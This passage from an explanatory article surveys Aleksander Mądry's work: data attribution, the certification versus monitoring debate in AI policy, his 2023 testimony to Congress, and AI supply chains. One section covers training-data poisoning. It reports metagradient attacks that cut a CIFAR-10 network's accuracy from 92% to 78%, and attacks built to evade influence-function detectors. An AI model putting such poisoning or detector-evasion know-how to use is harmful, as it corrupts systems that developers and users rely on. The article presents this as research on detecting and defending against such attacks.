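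Tracing worked much better over short windows of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved states of a model with 152 million parameters and traced only the next 100 steps. The LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 in all four windows, including the one in which the model was just starting to solve the problems. A developer can therefore find out which examples mattered during a chosen stretch of training. For a full run, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call finding the most influential data "a fundamental open problem". They adjust a finished model slightly toward and away from a text it has generated, then look for the training examples on which its loss changes most.

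People who ask where a chatbot got a claim often want a source that supports it, but the training examples that support a claim may differ from the ones that led the model to make it. Park and colleagues found this with a language model fine-tuned on short texts that state facts. An ordinary keyword search was much better than TRAK at finding the texts that stated a given fact. But when they fine-tuned the model again without the texts each method had picked, leaving out TRAK's picks lowered accuracy on the facts by 34%, compared with 10% for the keyword search's. Leaving out the texts that the dataset labeled as stating the facts lowered it by only 12%.

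The model could apparently learn a fact that its training text doesn't state. It might combine two other facts, or learn from "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" how to form the word "Korean". A search engine is better for checking whether a claim is true. Attribution is for finding out why the model produced the claim, which matters when the claim is false and no training text states it.

### Finding planted examples

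A company that trains a model on data from the internet cannot inspect all of it, and an attacker may have planted some of it. When the deployed model makes a suspicious mistake, the company can rank the training examples by their influence on that mistake and have people inspect the top of the list.

How well data attribution works depends on the method. The usual shortcut is the influence function, which uses only the finished model to estimate the effect of removing a training example. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that the formula assumes training has fully settled at a well-behaved minimum of the loss, which is usually not true of neural networks. In *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins found that even in simple models, influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing data when the model has about as many parameters as training examples,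 or more. They constructed attacks that a detector based on ordinary influence functions would miss, but that their rescaled version would catch with little extra computation.

Better attribution also helps attackers, since a method that finds the data that would most improve a model can also find the data that would most damage it. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter a small share of the CIFAR-10 training images and lowered a network's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack of this kind had lowered it only to 91%. An attacker needs to know a good deal about the training process to do this, but defenders can't assume that planted examples will be crude.

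Attribution can also expose a misleading test score. Ilyas and colleagues used their datamodels to find test images with near-copies in the training set. A network can classify such images correctly by memorizing the copies.

### From influential examples to a better model

A list of influential examples is not enough to fix a model. If the model labels a dog as a frog and the list contains 200 ordinary pictures of frogs, deleting them may correct that error but make the model worse at recognizing frogs.

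The practical reply from Mądry and his co-authors is to use the metagradient to choose the data. Engstrom and colleagues began with a set of training examples and estimated whether an extra copy of each would raise or lower the loss on a set of target questions. They added or removed copies accordingly for a random share of the examples, retrained, and repeated. Gemma-2B scored 36.7% on a reasoning test and 42.5% on a general knowledge test when fine-tuned on the resulting data, compared with 35.2% and 41.2% when fine-tuned on all the data. In a competition to choose training data for models that match images with text, the method beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten random data.

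The gains for Gemma-2B are small, and the procedure showed signs of overfitting because it tuned 270,679 counts to a handful of target questions. Someone also has to collect examples of the desired behavior before the metagradient can improve it, so underspecification returns in a milder form. Choosing examples of good answers is easier than writing a definition, but the examples can leave out a case that later matters.

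Adding up individual scores can also be misleading. If a training set contains two copies of the same picture, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both get a score near zero, but removing both may change the prediction. *GRASP* (2026) identifies duplicates and clusters of related texts as cases where simple addition works poorly, and its method adds a term for how examples interact.

The arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues contains a more troubling case. Worked examples, which show each step of a calculation, were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of training blocks as in the data overall. They were about equally common among the most harmful 5%, and their average score was near zero. Someone who relied on the average would have thrown them out. When the researchers did remove them and continued training for longer, the model solved none of the 200 test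 problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. (The worked examples had the same format as the test, which may account for some of the difference.)

The rankings of single blocks also did not carry over to another run. With a different random start, batch size or training algorithm, the correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.09. Ilyas and Engstrom address this variation by averaging results over several runs, which multiplies an already large amount of computation. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts, however, were again the most influential kinds of data. A developer planning the next model can probably learn more from kinds of data than from a list of individual examples.

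*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions that the examples that influenced a model most in the past "need not be the ones to show it next". The paper argues that attribution should help developers learn why some data works, and that they should judge it by whether it leads to better decisions about training. Mądry had set a similarly limited goal. On one of his slides, he asked whether these methods would let people fully understand large AI systems. His answer was no, but he thought they could provide "just enough dependable insight". Retraining experiments support the claim that the insight is dependable for fine-tuning and short stretches of training. Whether it is enough depends on how people use it, and there is still little evidence that it makes deployed systems safer.

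## Policy: overseeing systems that cannot be guaranteed

Certifying a system means showing, before anyone uses it, that it meets a stated requirement. Mądry doubted that anyone could state the requirement in full, so in his 2023 slides he proposed "Monitoring (& auditing)—not certification". Monitoring means checking a system's behavior while people are using it, and auditing means having someone examine how it works. Both can help find and correct faults, but neither guarantees that a system has none.

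Asked about safety-critical uses, Mądry questioned the approach of turning models into reliable components that an engineer could use without knowing what goes on inside them. Adversarial training was an attempt to build such components. His alternative was to "empower (instead of automate) humans", which requires tools for showing people a model's problems in a form they can understand and for making precise repairs.

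### Finding faults and repairing them

One of his examples was a method that he developed with Jain, Lawrence and Moitra. It relies on the fact that a model's mistakes often have something in common:

1. Take pictures of one class, say cats, and note which ones the model gets right.
2. Use a second model to place pictures and captions in one shared space, where a picture lands near the captions that describe it.
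3. Find the boundary in that space that best separates the pictures the model got right from the ones it got wrong.
4. Look for captions that lie clearly on one side or the other.

In the slides, "a photo of a cat inside" is on the correct side and "a photo of a white cat on the grass" on the incorrect one. Anyone who reads the two captions can see that the model has trouble with cats outdoors. But the method needs correct labels and can't find mistakes that have nothing in common.

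The example of a repair was model "surgery". A classifier recognized a police car on a road but called it a husky when there was snow on the ground. Researchers edited one layer of the network so that it processed snow the way it processed road, and the model then recognized the car. Data attribution can also help with repairs by identifying training examples that a developer could change.

### The same fault under each approach

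The difference between the two approaches is clearest in a case Mądry (2023) described to Congress in *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry*. A company screens job applicants with an AI tool, and a hidden fault biases the tool against graduates of one high school.

A certifier would write a requirement before the company bought the tool, for instance that equally qualified men and women must pass at nearly the same rate. The tool could meet that requirement, and similar ones for race and age, and still have the fault, because nobody would have thought to write a requirement about high schools.

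Under monitoring, the company records the tool's decisions and compares them. Suppose 30% of similar applicants pass. About 60 of the 200 applicants from this school should then pass, but only 30 do. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. An auditor looks for the cause, the supplier repairs the tool, and the company reconsiders the people it turned away.

Monitoring can miss the fault too, because someone still has to think of comparing schools. A complaint from an applicant could prompt them. Small numbers also make a fault hard to distinguish from chance. If only 10 graduates of the school had applied, a fair tool would pass one or none of them about 15% of the time. Even when monitoring did catch the fault, the tool had already wrongly rejected about 30 people.

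### When nobody can undo the failure

A company can revisit a hiring decision by rereading the application, whereas a fatal crash cannot be undone. This objection matters most for automated road vehicles, the subject of the workshop where Mądry presented his proposal, but his slides include no exception for irreversible failures.

The case for certification is strongest there, because monitoring is little help if the first failure is the disaster. At an MIT symposium in 2022, Eva Kaili, a vice president of the European Parliament, compared AI with medicines, which people in Europe trust because they know someone has checked them, according to MIT News' *Exploring emerging topics in artificial intelligence policy*. In an extreme example, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, imagined a war that begins and ends within a millisecond, before any person can make a decision, according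 to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's hearing transcript *Advances in AI* (2023). Mądry told the same hearing that he was "really worried" about this too, because people have no good way to make things safe when they happen that fast.

But a guarantee may be unavailable even where one is needed. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million independent trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble real use, and the result no longer holds if conditions change. Narrower claims are easier to certify, for example that a separate, simple mechanism will stop a car when its sensor detects an obstacle.

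Certification and monitoring work best together. Developers can certify the parts of a system whose requirements they can state exactly, and monitor the rest. If the remaining risk is too high and the harm would be irreversible, they should not deploy the system, which was the starting point of Mądry's argument in 2018.

### The AI Policy Forum

The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing formed the AI Policy Forum in late 2020. Mądry led it with Asu Ozdaglar, the college's deputy dean, and Luis Videgaray, a former finance and foreign minister of Mexico. Organizations around the world had already published dozens of documents on AI principles. The forum's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives its aim as helping governments make the practical decisions that principles leave open. For instance, most people favor both privacy and accurate medical models, but protecting patients' privacy can make a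 model less accurate and lead to deaths, so someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

The forum set up task forces on finance, mobility and health care. Mądry co-chaired the finance task force, according to AI Policy Forum's *People*, and the steering committee included officials from the OECD and the World Bank, a senior vice president of Google and a New York state legislator. The task forces previewed their recommendations at a first symposium in May 2021. According to the announcement in MIT News' *MIT researchers*, the symposium would look for separate policies for different uses of AI because a single national policy was unlikely.

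Some of the most specific proposals concerned health data. A group of researchers recommended changing regulations to encourage data sharing, paying private health institutions to prepare datasets, and making federally funded data easier for researchers to use.

The forum also planned an "AI Policy Framework", a toolkit setting out the options and trade-offs in each sector. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *MIT AI Policy Forum*, which describes the forum in the past tense, lists three events between May 2021 and September 2022 but no such framework. The forum probably contributed most by bringing regulators and researchers together.

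### What Mądry told the House

On March 8, 2023, a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Mądry testified to a House subcommittee on technology. His written statement made four points:

1. **AI will become part of everyday life and work.** Anyone can direct the new tools in plain English, so they will spread much faster than earlier ones.
2. **The benefits come with risks, including old ones.** When someone asked ChatGPT whether a pound of feathers or two pounds of gold weighs more, it answered that they weigh the same, probably because its training data contained a similar riddle many times. Mądry wrote that reducing and monitoring such risks, for example through auditing, should have the highest priority.
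3. **Treating AI as human leads to bad policy.** The law sometimes requires people to explain their decisions. It would be "misguided" to meet that requirement by asking a chatbot for its reasons, because a convincing answer doesn't show how the system reached its decision.
4. **Companies build AI systems on top of one another's.** This makes the results harder to predict and gives a few companies control over where, when and how people use AI.

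He also questioned what guarantees, "if any", such systems could provide, and wanted policy to help users check their outputs.

Representative Gerald Connolly then asked why the government would handle AI any better than it had handled social media. Mądry called regulation "a very important tool", but said that before any "premature regulation" the government should ask companies what they were doing and why, what objectives their algorithms had, how anyone would know whether the algorithms met them, and how the public could influence them.

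MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress* summarized these as questions about the "purpose and explainability" of the algorithms. "Purpose" is accurate, since Mądry's answer to Connolly was about objectives, but he did not mention explainability. His third point shows why the difference matters. A company can supply an explanation that sounds right and is wrong, whereas auditors can test a system against a stated objective and find cases where it clearly fails, even though the objective won't be a complete specification.

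### Whether to ask first or legislate first

Two of the other witnesses took clearer positions on regulation. Schmidt (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, proposed that online platforms should know who their users are, be able to establish where content came from, and both publish and answer for the algorithms that choose and promote content. Otherwise he trusted American companies and universities to develop AI well, and saw Congress's role as dealing with misuse at "the edges". His main concern was staying ahead of China.

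Merve Hickok, who chaired the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organization in Washington, thought the country was not ready for AI. In *Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Hickok, 2023), she called on Congress to legislate at once, warning that "waiting until harms emerge may be too late." She wanted laws on transparency and bias and supported a proposal for a new agency.

Mądry agreed with Hickok that the government should not leave AI to the technology companies, but he was less ready to say what the law should contain, because AI moves so quickly that even rushed rules might arrive too late. That speed justifies starting with questions only if the answers lead to action. Connolly said he "wouldn't bet the farm" on a rapid federal response, and Mądry replied that this was exactly what worried him.

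Hickok's warning also applies to monitoring, which finds many faults only after they have harmed someone. Her position is stronger for irreversible harms, and Mądry's is stronger where nobody yet knows what a good rule would be.

### Products built on other companies' models

Mądry's fourth point, the most original in his testimony, was about what he called an AI supply chain. A company that wants a hiring tool will usually buy one from a supplier that has combined models from other suppliers, and those models may all have started from the same base model. He had raised the subject a year earlier in MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Q&A* (2022), where he asked how to deal with divided responsibility and warned of "mono-cultures".

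In a monoculture, one fault can lead many employers to reject the same applicant. Suppose five employers use unrelated hiring tools, each with a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a given applicant. The chance that all five reject that person is 1 in 100,000. If all five tools inherit the same fault from one base model, the chance can be as high as 1 in 10. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, saw a similar risk in finance. He told the forum's 2022 summit that a provider many financial companies build on could matter as much to the system as a stock exchange. MIT News' *Q&A* reprinted his remarks from Politico.

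A few weeks after the House hearing, Cen, Hopkins and colleagues, in *On AI Deployment*, including Mądry, wrote that the way companies were deploying AI would probably make some existing policy efforts ineffective. A later paper by the same group explains why. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, represent each model or dataset as a point and draw an arrow from it to everything made directly from it. They use these diagrams to describe four problems:

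- **Components blend.** When a company fine-tunes a base model on its own data, the result mixes the two like ingredients in a soup. Different histories can produce the same final behavior, so nobody can reliably tell from that behavior which component caused a fault.
- **Interactions are hidden.** A company usually knows its direct suppliers but not all of theirs. It might buy a model and a dataset without knowing that both contain the same records, which can make the final model overconfident.
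- **Control is scattered.** A supplier can update its model in a way that no change further down the chain can reverse.
- **Chains can loop.** A language model writes articles that later become training data for its successor.

The paper also includes two case studies with proofs and experiments. In the first, explanations became less faithful as the supply chain grew longer or wider. US law requires lenders to explain why they refused a loan, so a bank that uses several suppliers' models could give customers the wrong reason. In the second, a base model that met certain fairness standards changed the trade-off between fairness and performance in the models built on it, even when their developers defined fairness differently. Hopkins and colleagues do not conclude that base models should ignore fairness, since ignoring it would also have effects further down the supply chain.

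These findings are a problem for certification, because certifying every component would not certify the product. They are also a problem for Mądry's alternative. An auditor can see that a hiring tool rejects too many people from one school, but finding the cause may require access to models and data that belong to companies the employer has never dealt with. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this limited view an "accountability horizon" and cites an argument that auditing, licensing, registration and disclosure are all poorly suited to the way companies build AI.

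Mądry asked the House who should be responsible for fixing a discriminatory hiring tool: the employer, the seller, whoever assembled the data, or the developer of the base model. He did not choose one, but he warned that a system could fail even if everyone involved had fulfilled their duty of care. This suggests that the law needs to assign responsibility for the whole product as well as for its parts.

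### What Mądry told the Senate

Three months later, he was ready to propose specific rules. Mądry (2023), in a second *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, addressed a Senate subcommittee on June 13 about a narrower subject, the effect of AI on how people get information and decide what to believe. He argued that AI had made realistic and persuasive content cheap enough for anyone to produce in bulk. He expected five kinds of harm:

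- More convincing spam and phishing, and automated accounts that pass tests meant to prove that a user is human.
- Scams and blackmail tailored to one person, for instance with a photograph from social media that AI has altered.
- Political or commercial campaigns run through artificial "friends", who mention a candidate or product between conversations about sports and movies.
- Artificial companions that lonely people find addictive.
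- A loss of trust in contracts, recordings and other evidence, because any record could be fake.

Some of his remedies were technical. AI companies could add an invisible watermark to what their systems produce, photographers could use cryptography to prove where a picture came from, and people could treat their photographs before posting them to make them harder for AI tools to edit. Mądry wrote that foolproof tools were not technically possible, but that these would add "friction", making abuse harder. His case for monitoring uses the same reasoning, aiming to reduce harm without a guarantee.

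He also proposed that the law require labels on AI-generated content shown to consumers. He cautioned that too many labels would lead people to ignore them, as had happened with cookie notices on websites. Incentives or mandates could speed up the use of watermarks and similar tools, and the public would need to learn to doubt unverified content.

His most demanding proposal drew on laws against money laundering. It would legally require providers of sufficiently capable AI to identify their customers, watch for suspicious activity and report it to agencies such as the FBI. Providers would therefore monitor users as well as the system, but he does not discuss the effect on users' privacy in the statement.

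### Whether reliability came before deployment

By Mądry's own account, companies did not wait for dependable models before building on them. He told the House that more than 900 organizations were already using OpenAI's base models, in sectors that included health care, finance and government. In the same statement, he wrote that AI systems were often brittle and that even experts had "a very poor understanding" of how serious the problem was. Not all of the organizations' uses contradict his original argument, which concerned critical ones. The companies he named included Snap and Spotify, where a bad song recommendation does little damage.

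In a footnote to his Senate statement, Mądry disclosed that he had recently begun a professional leave from MIT at OpenAI, a company that deploys AI systems, and was speaking only for himself. He became OpenAI's head of Preparedness, the team that assesses whether its models could cause severe harm, and the company reassigned him in July 2024. His departure to work on AI's economic effects was announced on May 21, 2026. In October 2026, news outlets reported that he was returning to work with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

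OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that guides the team's work, resembles the MIT center's aim in making deployment conditional. A model that reaches a set level of dangerous capability needs stronger safeguards before release. Mądry's congressional statements predate the framework, so the comparison is an inference, not his own. Certification also seems to have survived in some form, since the company must judge before release whether the safeguards are good enough.

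The center's condition was that models be reliable enough for the job people gave them, whereas the framework's condition depends on how much damage a model could do and whether the safeguards would prevent it. A more capable model therefore faces stricter requirements even if it makes fewer mistakes. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects graduates of one high school would not reach any of the framework's thresholds, however unreliable it was.
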